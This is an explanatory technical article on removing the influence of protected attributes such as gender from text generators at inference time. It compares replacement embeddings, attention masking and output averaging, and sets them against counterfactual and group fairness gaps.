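# Disabling protected-attribute tokens and embeddings in text generators at inference time, and whether their influence is removed

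## How a text generator is conditioned on gender or race, and what disabling guarantees

A conditional text generator is a language model that writes text from the preceding words and extra inputs, such as a user's identity, a product, or an attribute like gender. Some of these systems take a protected attribute as a separate input. A protected attribute is a characteristic that should not affect how well a system serves a person. US statutes forbid discrimination on race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, according to Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a university course text. Disabling the attribute means making that input uninformative during text generation, without changing the trained model.

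Some online shops now include a short text explaining why a recommended product might suit the shopper. Amazon launched such a tool, Help Me Decide, in October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Amazon Launches New AI Shopping Tool in US for the Indecisive*, 2025). Research systems typically learn to write these explanations from customer reviews. In *COFFEE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted the distinct features of a film that each Amazon review mentioned, a measure they call feature coverage. Men's reviews generally mentioned more features than women's, and an existing generator that learned from those reviews wrote explanations with higher coverage for men than for women. A woman may therefore get a less detailed explanation because other women wrote less detailed reviews. Human raters of both sexes judged texts with higher coverage to be more informative, detailed and helpful, so the difference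 is one of quality as well as style.

### Tokens, embeddings and attention

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one. For every token, the model stores an embedding, a vector of numbers that training adjusts. *Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation* (Li, Zhang and Chen, 2021) introduced PETER, the generator in the film example, which uses embeddings for users and items as well as words. Its input sequence starts with a token for the user and a token for the item, followed by the words of the explanation. PETER keeps separate embedding tables for users, items and words. A user's vector starts as random numbers, and training shifts it so that the model assigns a higher probability to what that user wrote.

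Attention moves information from one position in the sequence to another. At each layer and for each position *t*, the model computes a weight for every position *j* and mixes information from those positions in that proportion:

$$w_{tj}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}+M_{tj}\right)$$

Here $q_t$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the model computes from positions *t* and *j*, and their product scores how relevant *j* is to *t*. The constant *d* keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to one. In the mask *M*, a value of 0 leaves a score unchanged, while minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero, so no information passes from *j* to *t*. An ordinary left-to-right model masks all later positions. PETER does the same, except that it lets the user and item positions attend to each other.

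After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats until it produces an end marker. Each word thus depends, through attention, on the user and item vectors at the front. Li and colleagues found that this dependence was weak in a standard model, which gave little attention to the two identity tokens and wrote identical sentences for different users. They added a training task in which the model predicts the words of the explanation directly from the front positions. This task makes the text personal, and presumably also makes the user embedding encode more of the person's writing habits.

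### Where the attribute can sit

In the simplest design, the attribute has its own token, which Wang and colleagues put at the front of PETER's sequence. All men share one attribute embedding and all women another, and the model represents each user by this embedding paired with a user embedding. Swapping the shared embedding changes the user's gender as far as the model is concerned. In machine translation, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, similarly put the speaker's gender in front of each English sentence, as in "FEMALE Madam President". *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models For Controlling Speaker Gender* (2023) describes a variant in which a tag, F or M, replaces the token that starts the output. That tag can't simply be deleted, because the output has to start with some token. Race could be encoded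 in the same way, although the COFFEE experiments cover only gender and, for items, the price range of restaurants.

The attribute can also be encoded in an embedding meant to represent something else, especially a user embedding. User embeddings are still used with large language models. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learn one embedding per user and place it, as a short sequence of vectors, before the query to an eight-billion-parameter model. When they removed this user component, accuracy on a personalized film-tagging task fell from 75.1% to 65.7%, so the embedding holds a good deal of information about the user. Their model takes no gender input, but an embedding fitted to someone's history may still reflect gender.

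Finally, the attribute can appear in ordinary text. A prompt may state that the user is a woman, or contain material from which a reader could guess it. *Personality Latents* (2026), which conditions a frozen language model on a vector that represents a person, compares that vector with prompts that contain five of the person's own posts or a summary of ten. Amazon says Help Me Decide analyzes browsing activity, searches, shopping history and preferences. Gender is not on the list, but a shopping history can suggest it. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) found that the justifications general-purpose models give for decisions vary across demographic groups, with differences in length 5.9 times as large in Qwen3 32B as in LLaMA 3.3 70B.

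Disabling a protected attribute acts only on its own token or embedding. The attribute's effect on the text through that token or embedding is its direct influence. It can also have proxy influence, which is its effect through other inputs that correlate with it. An audit can deliberately count both, as *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) does for predictive models.

### Counterfactual fairness and two gaps

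Wang and colleagues define fairness relative to a quality measure *Q*, which can be any function that scores a text. In the film example *Q* is feature coverage. Let $Y_a$ be the text that the model generates for user *u* and item *i* when the attribute slot holds the value *a*. The generator is counterfactually fair with respect to *Q* if, for every user, item and alternative value $a'$,

$$P(Q(Y_a)\mid u,i)=P(Q(Y_{a'})\mid u,i).$$

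Switching the attribute input, with everything else held fixed, must leave the distribution of quality scores unchanged.

The term comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which uses a stricter definition in which changing the attribute also changes whatever it causes. In the paper's car insurance example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that bases its prices on car color fails the test even if race is not an input, because the same driver might have bought a different car if they were of another race. Similarly, a reviewer who had been a woman instead of a man might have led a different life, written different reviews and ended up with a different user embedding, whereas COFFEE keeps the existing embedding.

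The counterfactual gap measures how far a generator is from this narrower ideal. It averages, over all user-item pairs in a test set *D*, the change in expected quality when only the attribute input switches:

$$\text{counterfactual gap}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,i)\in D}\bigl|E[Q(Y_a)\mid u,i]-E[Q(Y_{a'})\mid u,i]\bigr|$$

COFFEE reports this as Ind-CF. It compares only means, so two distributions with equal means and unequal spread would show no gap. The experiments estimate each mean from three sampled texts. Because the formula takes absolute values, chance differences do not cancel out, so a measured value somewhat above zero is compatible with a true gap of zero.

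The group gap ignores the switch and compares the texts that people actually receive. With $D_a$ for the test pairs whose user has attribute *a*, and *Y* for the text served,

$$\text{group gap}=\left|\frac{1}{|D_a|}\sum_{(u,i)\in D_a}E[Q(Y)\mid u,i]-\frac{1}{|D_{a'}|}\sum_{(u,i)\in D_{a'}}E[Q(Y)\mid u,i]\right|$$

COFFEE reports it as DDP, for demographic disparity, and averages over pairs of groups where there are more than two.

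Two invented users, Anna and Ben, receive explanations for the same film. Anna's mention 2 features on average when the gender slot is set to female and 4 when it is set to male. Ben's mention 6 and 8, respectively. Switching the slot changes each user's average by 2, so the counterfactual gap is 2. The group gap compares Ben's average under male with Anna's under female, so it is 8 − 2 = 6. The other 4 features come from the difference between their user embeddings, which the switch does not change.

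Group averages can also agree even when nearly everyone's text depends on the token. This could happen if the male token added features for some men and removed as many for others. Kusner and colleagues warn that a constraint on the average effect permits strong discrimination against half the individuals and in favor of the other half.

### Equal quality with different content

Wang and colleagues decided against requiring that the text of recommendations not depend on gender at all, which would be a stricter standard than equal quality. They argue that removing every trace of the attribute from the user embedding improves fairness but damages personalization and eliminates desirable characteristics correlated with the attribute. If Anna cares about the script and Ben about the special effects, their explanations should differ on that point, but both should learn the same amount about the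 film.

Translation gives a stronger reason to keep some differences. "I am happy" becomes *je suis heureux* when a man says it and *je suis heureuse* when a woman does. Vanmassenhove and colleagues used English-French data from European Parliament speeches, in which men produced about 67% of the sentences. In one example, their system without gender tags gave a female speaker the masculine form, and adding the tag corrected it. Across a general French test set, the tag raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 37.82 to 39.26. Disabling the tag in that system could bring back the wrong endings.

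The same tag can also carry differences that are harder to defend. In the French data, *crois* ("believe") ranked higher among men's most frequent words than among women's, while *pense* ("think") ranked about the same for both, and *crois* expresses more confidence. A translator that chose between the verbs by the speaker's gender would match the corpus but make women sound less sure of themselves. Whether that counts as a difference in style or in quality is a judgment about the application. Disabling the tag can't separate the two, because it removes every difference the tag carries, including grammatical agreement.

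### What disabling guarantees

Suppose an engineer replaces the attribute embedding with a fixed vector or a random draw, or uses the mask to cut the token off. As long as the replacement does not depend on the person's attribute, the text is a function of the user input, the item input, the replacement and the random numbers used in sampling. Editing the attribute changes none of these. Therefore

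$$Y\perp A\mid (u,i),$$

which reads: the text *Y* is independent of the attribute *A* given the user and the item. The guarantee covers the whole text and hence every quality measure at once, so nobody has to choose a *Q* beforehand. It also makes the counterfactual gap zero by construction. A zero there confirms that the engineer cut the input properly and is no evidence about the group gap.

Disabling an attribute token must block every path from it to the generated text. In COFFEE's version of PETER, the user and item positions attend to the attribute token, so if only the explanation words were blocked from attending to it, the token could still affect them through those positions.

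When *u* identifies an individual, each value of *u* has only one recorded gender, so the independence stated in the formula is trivially true of logged data, even for a model with the token switched on. The formula is informative only as a claim about an intervention, namely that writing a different value into the attribute slot, with the user embedding held fixed, has no effect on the text. The user embedding could therefore, in principle, encode gender perfectly without violating the guarantee.

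Independence given the other inputs is weaker than independence overall. van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, a generator of synthetic data tables, arrange several fairness definitions on one scale. Each requires a prediction to be independent of the attribute given some set *R* of explanatory features. With *R* empty, the requirement is demographic parity, which rules out any difference between groups. With *R* containing every feature except the attribute, it is fairness through unawareness, and disabling belongs at that end. The distribution of texts that a group receives shows what is missing:

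$$P(Y\mid A=a)=\sum_{u,i}P(Y\mid u,i)\,P(u,i\mid A=a)$$

Disabling the attribute makes the factor $P(Y\mid u,i)$ the same for every group, but it does not change $P(u,i\mid A=a)$, the mix of users and items within group $a$.

Suppose a neutral replacement gives Anna 3 features and Ben 7, and every user in the population has an embedding that resembles either hers or his.

| User embedding resembles | Features after disabling | Share of women | Share of men |
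|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's (detailed past reviews) | 7 | 25% | 75% |
| Anna's (brief past reviews) | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| **Average features per text** | | **4** | **6** |

With the token disabled, women and men with the same kind of embedding get the same quality, but women still average 4 features and men 6. With the token active, each woman would have received one feature fewer and each man one more, for averages of 3 and 7. Disabling the token therefore halves the gap, from 4 features to 2. The remaining gap is proxy influence, because the mix of embeddings differs between women and men.

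In tabular data, much of a protected attribute's influence can remain after disabling. In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) applied DECAF's cuts to ten generators on an income dataset and a criminal-recidivism dataset. Most of these generators produce each column from other columns, and a cut feeds them a value drawn independently of the person. They then trained a classifier on the generated table and compared its predictions for different groups of real people. Cutting only the direct link from the protected attribute to the outcome left between about two thirds and all of the group gap, depending on the dataset and the family of generator, partly because some of the income models had no direct link to cut. Cutting every path removed far more of the gap, but in several cases the classifier then did little better than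 chance. These proportions may not hold for text, but a group gap also remained after disabling in the COFFEE experiments.

The method is attractive mainly because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and so requires no retraining. An operator can also reverse the change or apply it selectively, for instance by keeping the gender tag for French translation and disabling it for product explanations. The operator doesn't need a record of each user's protected attribute, which is useful because such records are often missing. The Amazon data in COFFEE contained users' names but not their genders, so the researchers inferred gender from the names with a classification tool and dropped every user whose name was ambiguous. A generator with the token disabled can serve those users as well. Attribute labels are still needed to train the token and to measure the gap between groups.

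There is also a statistical argument for training with the attribute and hiding it later, as *Eliminating Latent Discrimination: Train Then Mask* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2019) proposed for predictive models. A model that never receives the attribute tends to shift its effect onto correlated inputs, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. A model that receives it can assign more of the effect to the attribute's own input, which an engineer can switch off. It is uncertain how cleanly the effect separates, because training fits the user embedding at the same time. With the attribute switched off, the model also has to run on an input, or a combination of inputs, that may never have appeared in training. Golob and colleagues give this as the reason disabling the attribute can reduce fidelity, so the choice of replacement input matters.

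## Replacing the attribute embedding with a random, average or neutral vector

A model that joins the attribute vector to the user vector needs values in every position, so disabling the attribute means choosing a replacement vector. Wang and colleagues had to make this choice for NRT, an explanation generator from *Neural Rating Regression with Abstractive Tips Generation for Recommendation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017). NRT is a recurrent network with no attention to block. It carries all information about the user and the text so far in one vector, the hidden state, which it updates after every word.

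### The procedure in NRT

Wang and colleagues gave each user an embedding of 300 numbers and appended an attribute embedding of 100 numbers. NRT computes its first hidden state, a vector of 400 numbers, from the user embedding *u*, the item embedding *v* and two other inputs. With the attribute embedding $e_a$ appended, the original formula becomes

$$h_0=\tanh\left(W_a e_a+W_u u+W_v v+W_r \hat r+W_c c+b\right)$$

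Here $\hat r$ encodes the model's predicted star rating for this user and item, and the model uses the vector *c* to predict the words of the user's review. The matrices *W* and the constant *b* are learned, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. To disable the attribute, Wang and colleagues replaced $e_a$ with 100 values drawn uniformly from −1 to 1.

An engineer has to replace $e_a$ everywhere the model uses the joined vector. In the original NRT, the user embedding also feeds the two modules that compute $\hat r$ and *c*. If the engineer replaced $e_a$ only in the formula above, gender could still change the predicted rating, which NRT uses to control the sentiment of the text.

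The replacement must also not depend on the person's gender. The model stores its attribute embeddings in a table with one row per gender, so both rows need the same values. Filling the table with random numbers gives all men one random vector and all women another, and the texts can still differ by gender, though in an arbitrary way.

### Why a random vector can damage the text

The replacement vector has 100 values drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. Each value has a mean square of 1/3, so the vector's length is about √(100/3) ≈ 5.8, and nearly every draw falls between 5.2 and 6.3. Wang and colleagues do not report the length of the learned vectors, so 5.8 could be far too long or somewhat too short. The original NRT started its weight matrices from values between −0.1 and 0.1. Attribute embeddings started in the same range would have a length of about 0.58, a tenth of the replacement's. A standard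 normal start, another common choice, would give a length of about 10. Training then changes these initial lengths.

A random vector in 100 dimensions is also almost at right angles to any given vector, so it does not lie between the learned vectors for men and women. It is off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model received in training. The network trained on only two attribute vectors, and gradient descent adjusts $W_a$ mainly along the directions of those vectors. In other directions, $W_a$ stays close to its random starting values.

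A random replacement therefore passes mostly through untrained weights and adds noise to the first hidden state. With starting weights between −0.1 and 0.1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.33 in each of the 400 sums inside the tanh, which is substantial for a function whose output ranges only from −1 to 1. Stronger noise would push the tanh toward its limits, where differences between users and items barely change its output. Every later state depends on the first, so the noise can affect the whole text.

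In COFFEE, replacing the attribute embedding made NRT's explanations less similar to the users' own reviews on all three datasets. Off-distribution input may explain part of that drop, but removing gender information would also make the texts less like what each person wrote.

### One draw for everyone, for each user or for each text

Wang and colleagues also do not report whether all users shared one random vector. As long as the draw ignores gender, the counterfactual gap is zero in every case, but the consequences for users differ. Let *z* be the random replacement. For a given user and item, the variance of text quality splits into two parts:

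$$\operatorname{Var}(Q)=E[\operatorname{Var}(Q\mid z)]+\operatorname{Var}(E[Q\mid z])$$

The first part is ordinary variation from sampling words, and the second comes from the replacement vector. Suppose, for illustration, that the second part has a standard deviation of one feature.

If everyone shares one random vector, their explanations might all mention a feature more or less than they would have with another vector. The gap between groups doesn't change if the vector shifts everyone equally. But the network is nonlinear, so the vector may affect detailed reviewers more than brief ones, and then the gap also depends on which vector was drawn. An engineer who uses a shared random vector should try several and report the spread of the results.

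If each user keeps the same random vector, two women with identical user embeddings could receive explanations that differ by a feature or more for as long as they use the service. These differences mostly cancel out in group averages. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the random vectors would typically shift the difference between the two averages by only about 0.045 features.

Drawing a new random vector for each text leaves nobody at a lasting disadvantage, but it makes each person's texts vary more and the counterfactual gap harder to measure. If each mean is taken over three texts, as in COFFEE, and the vectors are drawn separately for each attribute value, the noise from the replacement alone would produce an apparent gap of about 0.65 features, although the true gap is zero. A tester can avoid this by using the same draws for both attribute values.

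### Zeros, the mean and a real value

The choice between zeros and the mean is easier to see after splitting the two learned vectors into a shared part *m* and a difference *d*:

$$e_{\text{male}}=m+d,\qquad e_{\text{female}}=m-d$$

Every user's input contained *m* during training, and the rest of the network adapted to it as if it were a constant. Replacing the attribute vector with zeros removes both *m* and *d*, while replacing it with the mean of the two vectors removes only *d*. For example, if the male vector contributes 0.9 to one of the sums inside the tanh and the female vector contributes 0.7, zeros contribute 0 and the mean contributes 0.8. The two replacements are the same only if the learned vectors are exact opposites.

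Researchers who study how language models work internally have compared the same options, because they often disable a component to find out what it does. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that replacing components' outputs with zeros was "too aggressive", because more of the model had to be left intact to maintain performance than when the researchers used means. This is probably because zeros give later components inputs unlike those they received in training. The experiment replaced internal activations, but zeroing an attribute embedding that feeds a hidden state poses the same problem.

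*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes another replacement, a constant chosen by optimization. For NRT, an engineer could freeze all the weights and fit only the 100 numbers of the replacement vector so that the model predicts held-out reviews as well as possible. The fitted vector would lean toward the gender that wrote more of those reviews, unless the engineer weighted the groups equally. A mean can be skewed in the same way. If men wrote two thirds of the training texts, averaging over texts gives a vector two thirds of the way from the female vector to the male one, while averaging the two embeddings gives the midpoint.

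Replacing part of a model's internal output with an average can leave most of the bias in place. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) examined a model that guesses people's occupations from photographs. They replaced the outputs of four attention heads, components that each compute their own attention weights, with their averages over all images. The association between gender and the model's guesses fell only from 0.381 to 0.362, on a scale where 0 means no association, and accuracy rose slightly. They warn that neutralizing a head biased toward one group can shift predictions toward another.

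An engineer could also give every user the same real value, such as male. The network received that vector throughout training, but never with a woman's user embedding. In the earlier example, the male setting gives both Anna and Ben two more features than the female setting, so an operator who cares only about coverage would choose it. But this makes one gender's texts the default for everyone, and in French translation it would give women masculine endings.

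Drawing a real value at random avoids picking a default. In *FairMask*, Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) tested a version of this on classifiers by shuffling the protected attribute among people at prediction time. On a census dataset, the gap between men and women in how often the model predicted a high income fell from 18 to 11 percentage points, and accuracy stayed at 83%. Switching a person's recorded sex still changed 7% of predictions, down from 20%. A trained classifier gives the same answer to the same input, so the shuffled value must have differed between the two runs. Keeping it fixed would have brought the figure to zero.

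FairMask replaces the protected attribute with a value predicted from the person's other data. It reduced the changed predictions to zero and the difference between the sexes to 10 points, hardly better than shuffling. In a text generator, a similar predictor could infer gender from the user embedding and restore the correct value for most users, which would defeat the purpose of replacing it.

### A neutral vector learned in training

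An engineer who plans ahead can train the model to work without the attribute. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced the technique, often called conditioning dropout, for image generators: one network trains both with a class label and with a null token that stands for no label. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) applies it to a generator of discrete tokens. For a protected attribute *a*, each training example would use

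$$\tilde a=\begin{cases}a & \text{with probability } 1-p\\ \varnothing & \text{with probability } p\end{cases}$$

The null value ∅ has its own embedding, learned along with the others. At generation time every user gets ∅, which the model has already processed many times in training.

The technique is common in speech generation. *GEPARD* (2026), a speech model, replaces the speaker input with a learned null vector in 15% of training examples and for speakers with too few recordings. A review generator could likewise use a null vector for people whose gender is not recorded.

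In *Learnable Classifier-Free Guidance Null Embeddings for Enhanced Controllable Speech Synthesis*, Tura-Vecino, Lacombe and colleagues (2026) compared a learned null vector with a fixed vector of zeros. They trained both versions of their speech generator with 10% dropout of each input, so each version had been trained with its null input. The learned vector still raised similarity to the target voice from 0.755 to 0.817, and listeners preferred the results. This is indirect evidence for fairness work, because the generator steered away from the null vector to strengthen the effect of the voice and text inputs, whereas disabling an attribute means generating from the null vector itself.

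Conditioning dropout also has a drawback for fairness. On examples where the gender token is hidden, training pushes the user embedding to encode gender, as it does in a model that never receives the attribute. With the null vector, the model may therefore write better text than with zeros or random numbers but keep a larger gap between groups. An engineer could reduce this pressure by updating only the null vector and the rest of the network on those examples, leaving the user embeddings unchanged.

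### Averaging the model's outputs

Another approach is to run the model under every attribute value and average the results. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, do this for classifiers. If $f(x,a)$ is the predicted probability for a person with features *x* and attribute *a*, the adjusted prediction is

$$\hat f(x)=\tfrac12\bigl(f(x,0)+f(x,1)\bigr)$$

The person's actual attribute no longer matters, and nobody has to choose a neutral vector. Arévalo and Oliva tested the method on three datasets, with three kinds of classifier on each. It reduced the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions by 5% to 53%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 percentage points. On the census data, the gap fell from 18.7 to 11.6 points with logistic regression but only from 19.3 to 18.4 with a random forest.

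Even the larger of those two reductions may not carry over to text. When Arévalo and Oliva flipped everyone's recorded sex, the logistic regression's gap was 17.8 points, so averaging the runs with recorded and flipped sex produced a smaller gap than either run alone. The gap in mean scores couldn't shrink this way, because averaging puts it exactly midway between the gaps in the two runs. The extra reduction presumably comes from the cut-off that turns scores into yes-or-no decisions, and a generator that samples its words has no such cut-off.

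Arévalo and Oliva prove that the averaged prediction is independent of the attribute if the other features are, and acknowledge that real features usually aren't. They also claim that the remaining difference in error rates is at most half the model's average sensitivity to the attribute input, and suggest using this bound to certify fairness. The bound can't hold in general, because a classifier that ignores race but relies on zip codes has zero sensitivity to the race input. The bound would then be zero, but the classifier's error rates may still differ by race.

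Feeding in the average attribute vector can give different probabilities from averaging the outputs for each vector, even if the model's scores respond linearly to the vector. Suppose such a model is choosing between two words. The first word's score is 4 higher than the second's with the male vector, and the two scores are equal with the female vector. The softmax gives the first word probabilities of 98% and 50%, which average 74%. With the average vector, the first word's score is 2 higher and its probability is 88%.

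For text, Banerjee, Java and colleagues (2023), in *All Should Be Equal in the Eyes of Language Models*, compared next-word probabilities across versions of a prompt in which they had swapped identity words, such as "man" for "woman". Their method, CAFIE, goes further than averaging. If *P* is a word's probability after the original prompt and *P′* its probability after the swapped one, CAFIE multiplies *P* by

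$$1+\tanh\bigl(-\lambda(P-P')\bigr)$$

and then mixes in about 1% of the original distribution. On a gender test with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, a score that combines fairness and language ability was 60.1 for the unmodified model, 65.5 with plain averaging and 77.3 with CAFIE. The language part of the score, measured across all attributes, fell from 91.8 to 87.3 with CAFIE.

CAFIE's output still depends on gender, however. Suppose "nurse" has a probability of 30% after "woman" and 10% after "man", while "doctor" has 10% after "woman" and 30% after "man". Banerjee and colleagues set λ to about 1,000 because most word probabilities are tiny. Before rescaling, that setting almost eliminates "nurse" after "woman" and doubles "doctor" to 20%. After "man", it almost eliminates "doctor" and doubles "nurse" to 20%, so the stereotype is reversed. Plain averaging would give both words 20% in either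 case.

### One word at a time or the whole text

A classifier produces a single number, but a generator makes a new choice at every word, so it matters when the averaging happens. Suppose a French translator always writes *heureux et fier* ("happy and proud") under the male setting and *heureuse et fière* under the female one. If the operator picks a setting at random for the whole text, each phrase appears half the time:

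$$P(y_1,y_2)=\tfrac12\sum_a P(y_1\mid a)\,P(y_2\mid y_1,a)$$

Averaging at each word gives instead

$$P(y_1,y_2)=\Bigl[\tfrac12\sum_a P(y_1\mid a)\Bigr]\Bigl[\tfrac12\sum_a P(y_2\mid y_1,a)\Bigr]$$

If the second adjective depended only on the setting, half of the texts would now mix the genders, as in *heureux et fière*. In a real model, the second adjective also depends on the first and would usually agree with it. Subtler mixtures could remain, such as an explanation that begins in one style and ends in another.

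An engineer can prevent the mixing by weighting each setting at every step by the probability it assigned to the words so far. This reproduces the random choice exactly but runs the model twice, so picking a setting at random takes less computation. Picking at random also guarantees an average quality halfway between the two settings, which no replacement vector does. The drawback is that Anna's explanations average 2 features under one setting and 4 under the other.

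For a model that is already trained, the mean vector and the embedding of a randomly chosen real attribute value are sensible replacements to try first, because both are close to what the network received in training. Wang and colleagues tested only the random vector in NRT, so their results are a poor guide to how much the other replacements would reduce quality.

| Choice | What it needs | Cost | Main risk |
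|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | Nothing beyond the model | One run per text | Off-distribution input; results depend on the draw |
| Zeros | Nothing beyond the model | One run | Removes what the learned vectors have in common |
| Mean of the learned vectors | The embedding table | One run | Output need not be midway between the groups' |
| Optimized constant | Held-out texts | Fitting one vector, then one run | Leans toward the larger group |
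| Same real value for everyone | A choice of value | One run | Makes one group the default |
| Real value drawn for each text | Nothing beyond the model | One run | Quality and wording vary from text to text |
| Neutral vector learned by dropout | Control over training | Retraining, unless planned from the start | User embedding may encode more of the attribute |
| Averaging at each word | Next-word probabilities | One run per attribute value | Mixes wording from different settings |

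## Masking attention to the attribute token

PETER gives the attribute its own token, so an engineer can leave the attribute embedding unchanged and mask the other tokens' attention to that token. Wang and colleagues did this in PETER during generation. Whether such a mask removes the attribute's direct influence depends on where in the calculation it is applied and which tokens and layers it covers.

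### Before or after the softmax

The attention formula adds the mask to the scores before the softmax, which divides the exponential of each token's score by the sum of all the exponentials. A mask value of minus infinity makes the attribute token's exponential zero, so the token gets no weight and adds nothing to the sum. The other weights are renormalized, meaning they increase so that they still sum to one.

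Suppose that, for one position, the exponentiated attention scores are 5 for the attribute token, 3 for the user token and 2 for the item token. Without a mask, the attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Masking the attribute token before the softmax raises the user's weight to 3/5 = 0.6 and the item's to 2/5 = 0.4. Setting the attribute's weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other two at 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to only 0.5.

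The second version weakens everything the position learns about the user and the item. It also fails to remove gender, because the attribute's score has already helped to set the other two weights. If 5 is the exponential for the male embedding and the female embedding gives 1.25, the weights come out as follows:

| Treatment | Attribute value | Attribute weight | User weight | Item weight | Sum |
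|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | Male | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| No mask | Female | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Zeroed after the softmax | Male | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Zeroed after the softmax | Female | 0 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Masked before the softmax | Either | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Zeroing the attribute token's weight after the softmax leaves the user and item information 1.6 times as strong for a woman as for a man. The model adds this information to the position's own vector, so the difference can change the generated words. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum corrects this, giving 0.6 and 0.4 for both genders.

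An engineer can also weaken the attribute token without blocking it. A mask value of log 0.5 halves the token's exponentiated score and gives attention weights of about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. With any partial mask, the text can still depend on gender, so the counterfactual gap is no longer guaranteed to be zero.

### The path through the user and item tokens

Blocking only the explanation words leaves a detour open, because the user and item positions also attend to the attribute token. COFFEE's version of PETER has two layers. In layer one, the user position still mixes the attribute's vector into its own. In layer two, the words attend to the user position and receive the attribute from there:

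$$h^{(1)}_{\text{user}}=f(u,i,a),\qquad h^{(2)}_{\text{word}}=g\left(h^{(1)}_{\text{user}},\,h^{(1)}_{\text{item}},\,h^{(1)}_{\text{words}}\right)$$

The attribute *a* does not appear in the second formula, but it enters through $h^{(1)}_{\text{user}}$. The item position offers the same detour.

Blocking all other tokens from attending to the attribute token in only one layer also fails. If the mask covers only layer one, the words can attend to the attribute position directly in layer two. If it covers only layer two, the user position and the words have already taken up the attribute in layer one, and their own vectors carry it forward. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, blocks attention across several neighboring layers at once to reduce this kind of bypass. The mask must therefore stop every other token from attending to the attribute token in every layer and every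 attention head. The attribute token can still attend to the others, because no other position uses the result.

In larger models, information about a protected attribute can take longer indirect routes around an attention mask. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025), words such as "nurse" activate gender-related units in the lower layers of a language model. Attention then moves the information to the last position, where it activates units in deeper layers. Blocking attention to the word only in the deepest layers would probably be too late to prevent this.

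Researchers who trace how information moves through a model use the same operation and call it attention knockout. *Back to the Question* (2026) studies how irrelevant images distract models that read both images and text. It compares a mask that stops only text from attending to those images with one that stops all other positions from doing so. The knockouts cover only the middle layers, which is reasonable for locating a route that information takes, but a fairness guarantee requires blocking every route.

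Wang and colleagues describe masking "the other tokens' attention on the attribute token", which suggests that the mask covered the user and item positions. They do not say whether it covered both layers or whether the remaining attention weights summed to one. They also do not report the masked model's counterfactual gap, which could have exposed a leak. The group gaps that remained after masking probably reflect proxy influence, but a faulty mask could have contributed.

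### What else the mask changes

An engineer could delete the attribute token instead of masking it. Deletion blocks every path from the token at once, but it moves the user, item and word tokens one position forward. COFFEE trains its model with the attribute token always in front, so masking keeps the other tokens in the positions they had during training.

The effect of position can be large when the hidden text is long. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) estimated how much one text reveals about another, once by deleting a third text and once by masking it. The estimate was 0.82 bits per token with deletion and 6.51 with masking, and the paper attributes the higher estimate to shifted positions. A single attribute token shifts the others by only one place, so the effect in PETER should be much smaller. The paper favors masking for conversations, where deleting one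 speaker's words would change how the model processes the replies. It notes, however, that information can still leak through other speakers.

Position can also reveal the attribute in an ordinary prompt. "Man" may take up one token and "transgender woman" several. Masking those tokens hides their content, but the words after them still have later positions in the prompt with the longer term. An engineer can avoid this by giving every attribute value the same number of positions, as COFFEE does with its single token.

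Attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention although they carry little information, further complicate masking. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads. Wang and colleagues placed the attribute token first. If it had become a sink, with weights of 0.90 on the attribute, 0.06 on the user and 0.04 on the item, masking it would again produce weights of 0.6 on the user and 0.4 on the item. The user's weight would then be ten times what it was in training, and the text could deteriorate for reasons unrelated to gender.

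Nobody seems to have checked whether PETER, which has only two layers, develops such an attention sink. An engineer can check by inspecting the attention weights. If the attribute token does attract most of the attention, replacing its embedding with the mean of the learned embeddings is a sensible alternative to masking, because the other tokens can still attend to it. Adding a meaningless start token before training would also help, because the model could use that token as the sink.

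An engineer needs a comparison to separate these side effects from the loss of gender information. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) argues that knockouts in general change the computation itself, so an experiment should also block other kinds of connections in the same layers. For a review generator, one could train with an extra, meaningless token and measure how much quality falls when the mask hides that token instead.

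### Checking an implementation

Most transformer software already includes a padding mask, which hides the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length. The mask applies before the softmax and usually covers every layer. An engineer can often disable the attribute by marking its token as padding.

Masking all attention to the attribute token can fail in an ordinary left-to-right model when that token comes first, because it can attend only to itself. Masking that connection makes the softmax divide zero by zero. The undefined result can then spread to the whole text, even though later tokens give the attribute token zero weight, because zero times an undefined number is still undefined. Letting the attribute token attend to itself avoids the problem.

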